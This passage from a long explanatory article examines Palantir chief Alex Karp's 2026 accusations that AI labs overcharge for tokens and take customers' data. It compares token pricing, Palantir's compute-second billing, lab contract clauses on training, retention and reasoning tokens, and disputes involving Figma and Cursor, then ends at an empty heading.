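Competition also keeps the price far below the value. A lab with no rivals could charge nearly $1 billion for work that earns a customer $1 billion. If a second lab has an equally good model and the same costs, the two can undercut each other until the price is close to what the computing costs. The customer then keeps almost the whole gain. If one lab's model is better, it can charge extra only for the difference. Open-weight models push prices down further, because any company with enough chips can sell access to them.

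A low price mostly reflects what a product costs to supply and how easily customers can switch to another seller, so it doesn't show how much the product is worth.

Karp also said that the labs lose money because customers refuse to pay what the models cost. This was already out of date for Anthropic, which made an operating profit of $974 million in the quarter that ended the day before the interview, though it did not publish the figure until October. It returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the next quarter, which included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive computing power it had bought at short notice. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, so customers will have to pay much more to cover its costs.

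A share of the gain would be hard to calculate. He and colleagues had 28 months of complete records and no stake in the answer, and they still couldn't say exactly how much AI had raised output, let alone profit. A lab and its customer would have to agree on such a number every year, with $300 million depending on it. The customer would argue that its own staff deserved the credit. Other suppliers might also want a share. If a lab, a cloud company, Palantir and a consultancy each asked for 30%, their claims would add up to 120% of the gain.

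Kahn compared tokens to electricity because he thinks value pricing makes little sense for a general-purpose technology. He added that Microsoft sells PowerPoint for a set fee and takes no percentage when a presentation wins a deal. Kahn acknowledged that many consulting firms selling AI services are starting to charge for results, but customers usually hand over only work that isn't central to their business. He too thought Karp's remedy would expose more of a customer's know-how to the lab.

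The comparison with electricity works for price but less well for quantity. A kilowatt-hour is the same from any supplier, and the customer's machines determine how many are used. With tokens, the lab trains the model that determines how much text is generated before an answer, then charges for all of it. A longer answer isn't necessarily better. Customers can limit this by lowering the model's reasoning setting, as UiPath did, or by changing supplier, but they can't easily check whether the extra reasoning was needed, which is a fairer objection to token pricing than Karp's.

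### How Palantir charges for AI

Kahn wrote that Palantir prices its own products as a share of the value. Palantir's documentation describes something much closer to a meter.

Palantir measures usage in compute-seconds. When a customer's application calls a language model through AIP, Palantir counts the input and output tokens, including any extended thinking, and converts them into compute-seconds, according to its *Compute usage with AIP Analyst*. The conversion rate depends on the model, and the rates for the largest and smallest models differ by more than a factor of ten. Searches of the ontology and other work on the customer's data also use compute-seconds.

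AIP Logic, a tool for building automated processes around a model, also has fixed charges. A process consists of blocks, each containing instructions for the model. Palantir charges 4 compute-seconds each time one of these blocks runs and 8 each time the model calls a tool, on top of the tokens, according to Palantir's *Compute usage with AIP Logic*. In its example, a process with two blocks and one tool call uses 16 compute-seconds per run:

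(2 blocks × 4) + (1 tool call × 8) = 16

If the model calls the tool twice, the run uses 24. The customer pays for the extra half whether the second call fixed the plan or repeated a mistake. Karp attacked this feature of token pricing, but Palantir itself sets its customers' capacity limits in tokens and requests per minute, which its *LLM capacity management* calls the industry's standard units.

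Customers with large contracts may pay on other terms. Both guides to compute usage tell them to speak to their Palantir representative before calculating anything. Palantir signed 73 deals worth at least $10 million in a single quarter, according to Fortune's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* (2026), and presumably negotiated most of them one by one. Some of those contracts could include a share of the gains. But Redress Compliance's *Palantir White Paper AI Platform Licensing* also describes Palantir's pricing as usage-based and rising with the breadth of the deployment, and warns that buyers who budget only for the pilot are regularly surprised by the bill when they expand. Redress advises companies on software contracts, so it gains when they worry about them, but Uber had a similar problem.

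Charging by use doesn't necessarily mean that a seller doubts its product, since Palantir charges for AIP that way too. It probably does so because it has the same problem as the labs: it pays for models and computing by the amount its customers use, so it could lose money on the heaviest users if it charged a flat fee.

Palantir does offer more help with keeping costs down. Customers can see how many tokens each tool call used and export daily totals for each model and application. Palantir also advises them to explore a new question with an agent, then move any calculation they expect to repeat into a function, an ordinary program that the model calls once. For the manufacturer with the late shipment, the model would call the routing program and read one result, so the manufacturer wouldn't pay for it to compare the routes step by step and reread every intermediate answer.

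The savings depend on how well the customer knows what it wants to ask. Palantir warns that an agent exploring an unfamiliar part of the ontology runs more searches and throws away more of the results than a fixed application would, and the customer pays for those searches too.

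## Whether the labs take customers' data and know-how

Karp's accusation of theft is harder to check than his complaint about price, because a company can see on an invoice that it is overpaying for tokens but may never find out that its know-how has leaked to a supplier. A week after the interview, Kahn concluded that there was no evidence the accusation was literally true, at least in the way Karp seemed to mean it.

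Both labs' business contracts forbid training on a customer's data without permission, but the contracts have exceptions, and some know-how can reach a lab without training. The most substantial complaint so far comes from the design-software company Figma and is about how Anthropic treated a partner.

### What the business contracts promise

Both labs use the term Customer Content for what a business sends to a model and what it gets back. These are the main clauses in OpenAI's Services Agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*:

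| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The customer "retains all ownership rights in Input" and "owns all Output" | The customer "retains all rights to its Inputs" and "owns its Outputs" |
| Training | OpenAI "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees | Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services" |
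| Other permitted uses | Providing the service, obeying the law, enforcing OpenAI's policies and preventing abuse | Exercising Anthropic's rights and performing its obligations under the contract |
| Competing with the lab | The customer may not use Output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI, with narrow exceptions | The customer may not use the service "to build a competing product or service" |
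| Limit on damages | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with one exception |

The OpenAI clauses come from its May 2025 text. The current version is dated 1 January 2026 and gives customers the same ownership of Output, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such documents. Fish quoted the same ban on training in August. ConductAtlas found that Anthropic's terms date from June 2025 and had not changed by late October 2026.

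A customer can agree to let a lab train on its data, sometimes very easily. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business joins the Development Partner Program by switching on a data-sharing setting. Anthropic may then use what the business submits for its own products and services, including to train models. A large company would want to know who in the organisation can change that setting.

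Feedback is another exception, because both labs may freely use a customer's comments about their services, in OpenAI's case "without restriction or compensation". An engineer who tells a lab exactly why its model fails at planning shipments may reveal more than the company's prompts do.

Under these terms, customers promise not to compete with the lab, but neither lab makes the same promise to its customers. Anthropic's clause is broader than OpenAI's because it covers any competing product, not just AI models. If Anthropic keeps entering new markets, more of its customers could breach the clause.

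A customer with enough bargaining power can get better wording. In the version of the agreement approved by the US government's purchasing agency in April 2026, OpenAI also promises not to use Customer Content "otherwise for commercial advantage" without explicit consent. Under that wording, OpenAI could still enter a customer's line of business, but it would need the customer's consent to use their prompts to do so. A business with valuable know-how could ask for the same wording.

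### Training and caching

On CNBC, Karp spoke of "caching your data and replicating your business" as if the first led to the second. Caching is separate from training, and only training changes a model's weights.

In the simplest kind of training, the lab has the model predict each next token in a text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Suppose the planners at the manufacturer with the late shipment have discovered that a cheaper resin can replace their usual one if it dries for six extra hours. If a lab trained a model on their prompts, the weights might encode that fact, and the model might later suggest the cheaper resin to a competitor.

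A single mention would probably have little effect on a model, since models reproduce text far more reliably when it appears many times in their training data. Customers are more likely to lose out because training on thousands of planners' conversations would make a model better at planning in general, which would help their competitors. No customer could identify its own contribution.

Caching saves computation without changing the model's weights. As a model reads a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers for each token, which it needs to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The provider can keep these numbers for a few minutes so that the model doesn't have to recompute them if the next request begins with the same text. When the cache expires, nothing from the prompt remains in the model.

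A customer that turned caching off would therefore pay more and gain no protection against training. Asking "Where is it cached?" still makes sense for security, because a hacker or a court can sometimes obtain data for as long as it exists, but the answer doesn't show whether the lab is learning the customer's business.

Both labs deny training on business data without consent. Anthropic said in September that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will" (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). A company's denial is weak evidence by itself, but Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and a false statement about something so important to its customers would have exposed it to lawsuits from them and from investors.

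The labs' treatment of publishers is a reason for suspicion. Kahn thinks the best example of a lab taking data to build a competing product is in his own industry, journalism, because the labs trained on huge amounts of copyrighted articles and now compete with publications as a source of facts. Fish expects them to treat business data the same way. However, most of the publishers had no contract with the labs, and the labs argued that copyright law allowed the training. That argument wouldn't release them from an explicit promise to a paying customer.

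### Stored logs and cloud access

A lab has to store a prompt to train on it later. Some businesses therefore ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep inputs and outputs after processing them, with stated exceptions. Fish points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each require customers to get separate approval for it.

The retention rule that came with Fable 5 in June removed this option for Anthropic's best models, which the company classes as Covered Models. In November, these included every version of Claude Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2, but not Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company automatically deletes the stored text at the end of the period, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep the text. Automated systems check the stored text for harmful use. Anthropic argues that some misuse only becomes visible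 across many requests, such as an attack carried out in small, innocent-looking steps.

When Karp asked on 1 July whether the labs were keeping customers' data, Anthropic was keeping data from its best generally available model for at least 30 days. Commenters in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quoted a statement in which Anthropic had promised not to use the data to train new models or for any purpose other than safety. Many regulated businesses objected because a promise to limit how data is used protects them less than not keeping the data at all.

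The rule also weakened the protection customers get from the big cloud providers. Kahn wrote that most large companies reach the models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and that the labs' policies rule out direct access to business customers' prompts and outputs. This is about right for most Claude models, since Anthropic's terms state that the technology it supplies to Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI gives it no access to what customers send or receive there. But the terms make an exception for Covered Models, so Kahn's summary already overstated the protection for Fable 5 when he published it.

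Businesses pushed back, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Willing reports that Anthropic, after discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers, announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The data for safety monitoring would be stored in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and the customer would decide who reviewed anything suspicious. OpenAI had announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August, which is meant to check for misuse without keeping prompts and outputs.

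The headline on Willing's article overstates how far Anthropic retreated. In November, the default retention period for Fable 5.2 was still 30 days. Eligible customers could have zero data retention while they waited for the new system, but only for their own internal applications. Anthropic could also withdraw the arrangement. Buyers would still have to check what zero retention covers, and Willing suggests asking separately about logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals.

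### Employees' personal accounts

The business terms do not apply when an employee uses a personal account. Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train on a user's chats unless the user opts out. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic trains on material that the user gives feedback on or that has been flagged for safety review, according to the clause that ConductAtlas (2026) reproduces.

A planner who pastes the resin process into a personal Claude account may therefore send it into a future model without Anthropic breaking any promise. This is probably the easiest way for a business to lose know-how to a lab. The business can reduce the risk by giving staff business accounts and blocking personal ones.

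### Who owns customised weights

"Stealing the weights" could describe something real only in fine-tuning, where a lab trains a model further on a customer's own examples.

Engineers often fine-tune a model by leaving its original weights alone and training a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, that modifies what the model does. The adapter contains what the model learned from the customer. It can be much smaller than the weights it modifies. For example, a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers. A common kind of adapter represents the changes to that block with two thin blocks, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, which together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original.

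Anthropic treats a customer's training examples as Customer Content, so it isn't allowed to train its general models on them. Its terms don't give the customer ownership of the custom model trained on them. OpenAI's agreement likewise gives customers only a limited right to use its services.

A lab would be stealing in a fairly ordinary sense if it used a customer's examples to improve the model it sells to everyone, or let the customer's competitors use the adapter. Karp cited no case of either. A departing customer would gain little from taking the adapter, because it works only with the model it modifies, which the lab owns.

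### Usage statistics

A lab can learn a lot about a customer without reading its prompts. To bill by the token, the lab has to know how many tokens each customer uses, on which models and when. Neither lab's definition of Customer Content includes these counts. If a start-up's bill grows tenfold in a year, the lab can infer that the start-up has found something people want.

The labs also study what people use their models for. Kahn reports that both do economic research on anonymised data from their consumer services and from businesses that connect to them directly, but not from businesses that use the models through cloud providers.

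Supermarkets have the same advantage when they choose which own-brand products to launch, because they know which brands sell. The brands don't like it, but few people would call it theft. This advantage may be a bigger danger than training for a software company that buys most of its tokens from one lab, and no clause about Customer Content prevents the lab from using it.

### What Palantir can promise about outside models

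When a customer chooses Claude or GPT in AIP, Palantir can control what goes into the prompt. Once the prompt is sent, Palantir's promises about the data are only as reliable as the terms it has obtained from the lab or the cloud provider.

Anthropic allows "certain products built on Claude" to offer their own business customers zero data retention on models such as Fable, under terms agreed with Anthropic. For a Palantir customer to use Fable without leaving a stored copy of its data, Palantir would therefore need such an agreement and the customer would have to be eligible.

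No lab receives the text if the customer picks an open-weight model that Palantir hosts, although Palantir still does.

### Fish's argument about hidden reasoning

The contracts protect Input and Output, but Fish argues that a model's reasoning tokens may be neither, which would leave them unprotected.

He compares the model to a consultant. A company gives the consultant a confidential financial forecast and asks for next year's headcount budget. The consultant fills a notebook with calculations, gives the company a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook. The contract covers the question and the answer but doesn't mention the notebook. The notebook stands for the model's reasoning tokens, which can be several times as long as the answer.

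OpenAI has given competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding this text, and Anthropic returns the raw reasoning encrypted so that only Anthropic can decode it. Fish also cites Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to help train competing models. He argues that if ordinary answers are worth that much effort, the reasoning behind them must be worth more, and concludes that the labs may well be training on it.

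Fish has an interest in the matter because Ditto's software keeps applications running without the cloud, so his company benefits when businesses worry about sending data to someone else's servers. Ditto also works on American defence programmes, and it moved off Anthropic after the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. But anyone can check his reading of the contracts.

He is right that the definitions of output are loose. OpenAI defines Output as "output from the Services based on the Input". Hidden reasoning arguably fits, because the service generates it from the input. But the same agreement describes customers as people who "receive Output", and they don't receive the hidden reasoning. Anthropic defines Outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs". It sends the encrypted reasoning back with the answer, so the customer could argue that the reasoning is part of the response.

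His conclusion is much weaker, because the contracts protect the Input itself. If the reasoning repeats figures from the forecast, a lab that trains on the reasoning is using the forecast to improve its model, which the ban on training forbids.

Both labs' confidentiality clauses also protect more than Customer Content. They allow the lab to use a customer's confidential information only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the contract. Anthropic's clause extends to anything a party "would reasonably understand to be confidential or proprietary", so it can protect information that the contract doesn't specifically mention.

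The data-processing terms help less. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) defines Customer Data as information submitted by or for the customer, which on its face excludes model-generated text. OpenAI's terms (2025) cover personal data that the company processes for the customer, wherever the data appears, so they would cover a reasoning trace that named a planner but not one that was only about drying resin.

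A smaller gap remains if the hidden text contains a clever method for comparing shipping routes but none of the manufacturer's own facts. The model came up with that method, so the manufacturer didn't disclose it, and a lab could argue that it is free to keep the method. The lab could gain some general skill at planning this way.

Two details that Fish doesn't mention also support him. OpenAI's May 2025 text omits the confidentiality clause from the list of clauses that survive the end of the contract, while OpenAI's government version includes it. The omission matters little for prompts, because OpenAI promises to delete Customer Content within 30 days of termination, with some exceptions. It could matter for reasoning tokens if they aren't Customer Content. In an addendum to the government version, OpenAI also gives "System Data" as an example of data other than Customer Content. This shows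 that OpenAI recognises a category beyond Input and Output, though it doesn't show that reasoning tokens belong to it.

Fish offers no evidence that either lab trains on customers' reasoning tokens. He infers it from the tokens' value and the secrecy around them. A simpler explanation for the secrecy is that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy. The labs can also produce as much reasoning as they like by giving their models their own problems. A customer's reasoning adds only the customer's facts and real problems, and the contracts already protect most of that.

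Still, his remedy is sensible. He wants each lab to state whether reasoning tokens count as Output, which would take about a sentence. A week later, Anthropic said it had never trained on "enterprise data" without permission. That phrase sounds broader than Customer Content, but it comes from a public statement rather than a contract term.

### Figma and Claude Design

Labs often develop products with design partners, companies in a particular industry that get early access to new models and help test them. Kahn thinks Karp may have a point about these partnerships, because labs often see much more of how design partners use their models than of how ordinary customers do.

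Figma makes software for designing websites and apps. According to Kahn, who relied on June reporting by The Information, Anthropic had been working with Figma and its competitor Canva on a Claude design tool. Mike Krieger, a senior product executive at Anthropic, sat on Figma's board.

Figma then discovered that the tool competed with its own features much more directly than, in its view, Anthropic had disclosed. Figma pulled out of the launch, and Krieger suddenly left the board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, later said at a private event hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that Anthropic had been "not consistently candid in their communications" about the scope of the tool. OpenAI's board had used almost the same words about Sam Altman when it dismissed him in 2023.

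Kahn describes this as at least one case in which a lab may have used a partner's access to build a competing product. In the remarks Kahn quotes, Field complains that Anthropic was not open about what it was building, but he doesn't claim that it trained on Figma's data or copied its designs. Kahn reports no similar complaint from Canva, and he includes no reply from Anthropic to Figma's account.

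The case is still worrying because a lab can learn a company's plans through a partnership or a board seat without taking any data. A partner explains what its users struggle with, which features matter and what it plans to build next. A director hears much of the same in board meetings. Directors have a legal duty to keep a company's secrets, but an executive who has learned where a market is going can't forget it when planning a product.

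The standard contracts give a design partner little protection. Much of what the partner tells the lab could count as feedback, which the lab may use freely. The terms are also weaker for early versions of products. For these, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) give no warranty that a customer's content will be secure, and Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the fees paid in the past year, whichever is less. A company of Figma's size would presumably negotiate its own agreement, and a smaller partner should try to do the same.

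### Cursor and the drug companies

The other accusations come from people who invested in Palantir. Kahn reports that Jason Calacanis, a venture capitalist and early Palantir backer, alleges that Anthropic used data from the coding start-up Cursor to help develop Claude Code. Cursor used Claude models heavily, and Claude Code then largely overtook it in popularity.

Cursor's prompts would have been useful to Anthropic's product team. A coding tool's prompts tell the model how to behave, which tools it can call and which parts of the customer's code to look at, and choosing these well is much of what makes such a product good. If the team had studied the prompts, Anthropic would have breached the confidentiality clause of its standard terms, even without training a model on them.

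But Anthropic didn't need to read them to build Claude Code. Its own engineers write code all day, anyone could buy Cursor and see how it worked, and Anthropic would have seen the demand in Cursor's growing bills. Claude Code's success is about as likely under either explanation, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Kahn says the accusers have axes to grind.

Another venture capitalist, Chamath Palihapitiya, has pointed to drug development, where Anthropic formed partnerships with Eli Lilly and other drug companies, then announced that it intended to start its own drug programme. Palihapitiya was also an early investor in Palantir and hosts the *All-In* podcast with David Sacks, another critic of Anthropic. Anthropic describes the programme as a way to improve its science tools. Kahn found it unclear whether the company would try to sell any resulting drugs itself or work with a drug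 company.

According to Kahn, Palihapitiya's point is that the partnerships came before the programme. That is a fair reason for Eli Lilly to reread its contract, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic used any partner's data.

An investor with a stake in Palantir can still be right. Calacanis and Palihapitiya could settle the question by producing documents or a witness, but Kahn doesn't mention any such evidence.

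### Competing with a customer and using its data

The three cases combine two complaints that can each occur without the other: that a lab competes with its customer, and that it misuses the customer's data.

Kahn mostly answers the first concern, that a lab will compete with its customers. He writes that Anthropic is not about to start producing corn like Archer-Daniels-Midland or jumbo jets like Boeing, which is surely right. He finds it far-fetched that the lab wants to enter every industry rather than build tools that help its models work there. But a manufacturer worried about its resin process fears that the process will reach another manufacturer through the model, not that Anthropic will make plastics. For that concern, the ban on training matters more than the lab's ambitions.

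Software companies have more reason to worry about the lab itself, because a lab can build software. Their contracts don't forbid it.

A customer trying to prove that a lab misused its data would have to show that the lab kept the customer's text, that the text went into a training set or reached a product team, and that a model or product changed as a result. The best evidence would be the lab's records, including lists of what each training set contained and logs of who opened stored prompts.

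A customer could also test for leaks by putting 100 invented part numbers into its prompts, repeating them often, and keeping another 100 secret. When the lab releases a new model, the customer pairs each planted number with a secret one and tests which of the two the model is more likely to produce. If nothing leaked, it should be the planted number in about half the pairs. By luck alone, it would be the planted number in 65 or more of the 100 pairs less than once in 500 attempts. A result near 50 would prove little, because models don't memorise everything they train on.

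Customers have some right to audit the labs. Anthropic lets them audit its controls and its compliance with the data-processing addendum, normally no more than once a year and at their own expense. OpenAI allows similar audits where data-protection law requires them, but treats the results as its own confidential information, so a customer that found a problem might not be free to publish it. Both audits concern compliance with the data-processing terms, so a customer that wanted to inspect a training set would probably have to negotiate for that.

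A dispute might not become public either, because both labs send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Customers can ask a court for certain orders, such as one to stop misuse of their intellectual property. Still, because most disputes go to arbitration, the lack of a public judgment against a lab is only weak evidence that no customer has complained.

The damages a customer could recover would often be small compared with the harm. Suppose the manufacturer spends $500,000 a year on Claude and loses $3 million in profit because its process leaks. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and limit other damages to the $500,000. OpenAI's terms allow a claim for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, up to what the customer paid in the past year. That limit doesn't apply if the customer can prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberately training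 on the customer's data would probably qualify.

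## How executives, the press and the labs responded

Some journalists described Karp's 1 July attack as a breakdown and others as a sales pitch, while Axios saw it as a sign that American companies were turning against the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic did not reply directly for at least ten days. By the end of the month, the argument had spread to whether the US government should restrict open-weight models.

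### Meltdown, sales pitch or revolt

On the day of the interview, SiliconANGLE described Karp as being in "meltdown mode" and noted that other outlets were calling the interview a "televised nervous breakdown". Axios reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump White House's AI czar, defended Karp on X, writing that when "legacy media types" call an interview a "crash-out", that is "your first clue that he is actually saying something extremely insightful". Mockery is weak evidence of insight, though, because people also mock bad arguments.

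In *When the sovereign AI diagnosis goes prime time* (2026), a guest column published by SiliconANGLE on 6 July, Amit Eyal Govrin called Karp's delivery "unhinged" but agreed with his diagnosis. Govrin runs Agentcy Labs, a consultancy that helps companies build AI systems they control, so Karp's argument more or less promotes his business.

The Next Web called Palantir's nine-point post "a pitch dressed as a principle". Palantir had said the same week that it had won accreditation for NATO's classified network, and the post would suit governments and armies buying AI. The post's core claim is that data and weights are real sources of advantage and that handing them to someone else is risky, which The Next Web still found reasonable. The post could be a sales pitch whether or not the labs deserved its criticism.

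Axios wrote on 2 July of a "revolt" against the American labs. The companies it named, such as Coinbase and Cursor, had turned to Chinese models to save money. The evidence for that was solid, but "revolt" was a strong word for it, and Axios named no company that had left because a lab took its know-how. Axios also reported that developers blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the government's restrictions on new models because he had talked so much about their risks. One developer was using Anthropic's tools less, partly for that reason.

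About nine days later, in a Wall Street Journal column republished by ChinaTechNews, Tim Higgins described a fight between established technology companies and AI newcomers (Higgins 2026, *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*). This account better explains why these particular people were complaining. That Thursday, shares in Microsoft and IBM had initially fallen after a report that Starbucks was using AI to replace software it bought from them. Higgins also observed that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been raising similar concerns without anyone accusing him of a meltdown.

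Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also criticized other labs that week, while launching a paid tier for a new model. He told Bloomberg that some of their prices were "very extreme" and their margins very high. Karp had told CNBC nearly the opposite, that customers refuse to pay what the models cost. The two claims are compatible if a lab profits on each token but spends more than those profits on training its next model.

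### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Sacks also accused Anthropic of entering markets where other companies had been building on its models, citing Claude Code, Claude Science, Claude Security and Claude Legal. He called the pattern consistent: "Watch where value is being created, then move in directly."

For software companies, this is a better argument than Karp's. Anthropic can see from customers' bills which of them are growing, without training on anyone's data or breaking any contract.

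But the list of products shows only that Anthropic entered these markets, not how it chose them. Coding, law, security and science all involve a lot of expensive work with text, so anyone planning products for a language model would probably have thought of them without looking at any customers.

Nolan reported that Sacks called Karp "exactly right" on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, and said OpenAI and Anthropic had formed a duopoly that leaves businesses too little leverage over their own data and infrastructure. Sacks was a longtime critic of Anthropic, and his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya was an early investor in Palantir.

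Two customers' experiences count against the duopoly claim. SiliconANGLE's *From tokenmaxxing to sovereign alpha* (2026) describes how Anthropic became the start-up Lindy's largest expense, bigger than payroll. Lindy moved to another model provider and says it cut costs while improving performance on its main tasks. The design company Canva lowered its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from 30% to 20% because its AI features cost more to run than expected. It then switched to its own models for much of the work and sent each task to a suitable model, which reportedly cut the cost per AI task by about 90%.

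Customers of a real duopoly couldn't leave so easily. But both companies employ many engineers and know how to switch models. Sacks's claim may be closer to the truth for a hospital group or a regional bank that has paid someone else to build Claude into its systems.

### Nadella's second payment

Nadella wrote in June that companies should worry less about picking the best model than about building a "learning loop" on top of models, according to The Free Press Journal. On 12 July he published a more pointed essay on X, "The Reverse Information Paradox". It had 6.2 million views by the next day, according to PPC Land.

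The title refers to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Someone selling information has to show it before a buyer can judge what it's worth, but a buyer who has seen it already has it for free. Nadella argued that AI shifts the risk to the buyer, who has to give up both money and "the proprietary knowledge you must reveal to make that intelligence useful".

He was less worried about the documents a company uploads than about what he called exhaust: the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and especially the corrections people make. Suppose the model at the manufacturer with the late shipment proposes delaying one customer's order. The planner replies that this customer cancels after two days but another will wait a week, and the model produces a better plan. That exchange contains a mistake, an expert's reason for rejecting it and an improved answer,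 which makes it very good training material. A few thousand such exchanges would capture much of what the planner knows.

However, the labs' business contracts forbid training on such exchanges without the customer's permission. Nadella quoted Karp's line about customers wanting to own the means of production, then wrote that "the current regime does precisely the transfer Karp and companies fear." This overstates what happens by default under those contracts. PPC Land noted that Nadella cited no research measuring the transfer and proposed no way to measure it.

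Nadella's complaint about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is more persuasive. He accepted that labs need to train on public data, but found it "ironic" that they restrict customers from distilling their models. Both labs' terms forbid customers from using the service to build certain competing products. A manufacturer that has paid for a million answers about its own shipments might reasonably want to train a small model on them, but may need legal advice on whether the terms allow it.

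Nadella's advice came under five headings: control, capability, choice, cost and compound. A company should:

- write its own private tests of what good work looks like, and keep its records of decisions and corrections;
- train or tune models inside its own cloud environment;
- make sure it could keep working if any one model disappeared;
- keep the software that assigns jobs to models separate from the models, so that each job can go to the cheapest one that does it well.

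The fifth heading, compound, is the result he expected from the other four, a company whose AI keeps improving from its own experience.

Microsoft sells much of what a company would need to do this, including, as Nolan hinted, the cloud environment and orchestration layer. Its Microsoft Foundry, which is unrelated to Palantir's Foundry, offers Microsoft's own models, its partners' models and deployments that customers control. Microsoft has put billions of dollars into both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would gain from their success, but it would gain more directly if customers got their models through Microsoft. SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft wanted to eventually stop paying Anthropic for models.

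Nadella's essay didn't name any Microsoft product or change any of Microsoft's own contract terms. PPC Land also pointed out that he didn't explain how a small company without the engineers to build a training environment could follow his advice.

### Palantir's white paper

Palantir had published its own advice in a white paper, "Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI", a few days before Nadella's essay. Higgins called the paper dense and said it laid out 15 steps that companies and governments could take to protect themselves from labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

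Gough, in *Palantir Just Made the Case for Crypto with AI*, summarised the main ideas for cryptocurrency investors:

- Providers should keep no prompts or outputs and should not reuse them for training.
- Customers should be able to switch between models.
- Customers should keep ownership of their data, workflows and institutional knowledge.
- Customers should verify the computing they rely on instead of trusting whoever runs it.

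Gough saw the last of these as an opening for blockchains, which could permanently record what a computer did. But a customer doesn't need a blockchain for this. With remote attestation, the chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature before sending any data. This can confirm that the expected program is running, but not that the program is harmless.

Advice about retention is more practical than the slogans in the nine-point post, because a buyer can put retention terms in a contract. But in July, a company that insisted on zero retention would have had to give up Claude Fable 5.

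### Dependence on Palantir

Palantir advises customers to make sure they can switch models, but switching away from Palantir is harder. In theCUBE Research's *Open Model, Closed Environment*, Govrin rated the Palantir and Nvidia system highly overall but noted that only its model is open. AIP, Foundry, the ontology and Apollo all belong to Palantir. His test for any supplier is whether a customer could copy its software, change it and run it without the supplier. Customers can increasingly do this with Nvidia's Nemotron, but not with Palantir's software.

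The system also runs entirely on Nvidia's chips. A customer avoids the labs' token prices but has to buy hardware from one company, whose prices and delivery times it can't control either. The customer could in principle move Nemotron's weights to another company's chips, but it would have to do much of the engineering it had paid Palantir and Nvidia to do.

SiliconANGLE's August article applied the same scrutiny to the other suppliers:

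| Supplier | What it offers | What the customer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The strongest models | Metered prices, usage policies, availability and how long each model stays on sale |
| Palantir | The ontology, permissions and deployment | Proprietary software |
| Microsoft | Cloud, data tools and integration | Its platform, its product plans and American law |
| Nvidia | Chips and the software that runs on them | The supply of its chips, and its CUDA software |

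Palantir is an American company, which is a further problem for customers outside the United States. Govrin mentioned the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even when it is stored abroad. The law seems a minor danger for an air-gapped system on the customer's own machines, because Palantir wouldn't hold the data. Losing updates is a bigger danger, because the American government could restrict software or chips much as it barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June.

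European governments had such concerns before Karp's interview. France's domestic intelligence service decided to drop Palantir, which shows that a customer can leave but not how much leaving costs. Leaving may be harder for England's National Health Service, which in 2023 awarded a Palantir-led consortium a contract worth up to £330 million for a shared data platform. International Policy Digest accepted that Palantir may not sell the data or train on it, but thought the more important question was whether the health service could leave without severe disruption.

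The criticism is fair, but Govrin has a competing approach to sell. He and SiliconANGLE recommended that customers own a fully open-source version of the software around the model, which is close to what Agentcy Labs helps them build. SiliconANGLE admitted that running models in-house costs more at first, and that a large international deployment could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Many institutions will prefer to depend on Palantir, and they would be wise to negotiate exit terms before they sign.

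### The labs' first replies

Around 11 July, Higgins reported that neither lab had directly responded to Karp, though both had policies against training on enterprise customers' data. An unnamed insider at one of the labs told Higgins, "We would be fools reacting to Karpian theatrics," and said Karp did well "talking his own book", an investors' phrase for promoting what one already owns.

The insider was right about Karp's interest, which Karp had admitted on air, but this didn't answer the accusation. The labs' silence doesn't support the accusation, because answering a competitor's every insult draws more attention to it, and both labs already had a written policy they could point to.

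By August, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that customers' data was secure and that they didn't use it to train their models, according to NDTV's *AI Firms Like Anthropic Are Trying to "Drug Addict" Us*. OpenAI added that it uses a business's data to improve models only if the business opts in. In September, Anthropic said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

These statements answer Karp's charge of theft about as well as a company's own assurances can. They don't address Sacks's charge, because a lab could keep every promise about training and still launch a product that competes with its customers. Fish sided with Karp in an August commentary in Fortune, arguing that the promises might not cover hidden reasoning.

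### The open-weight letter

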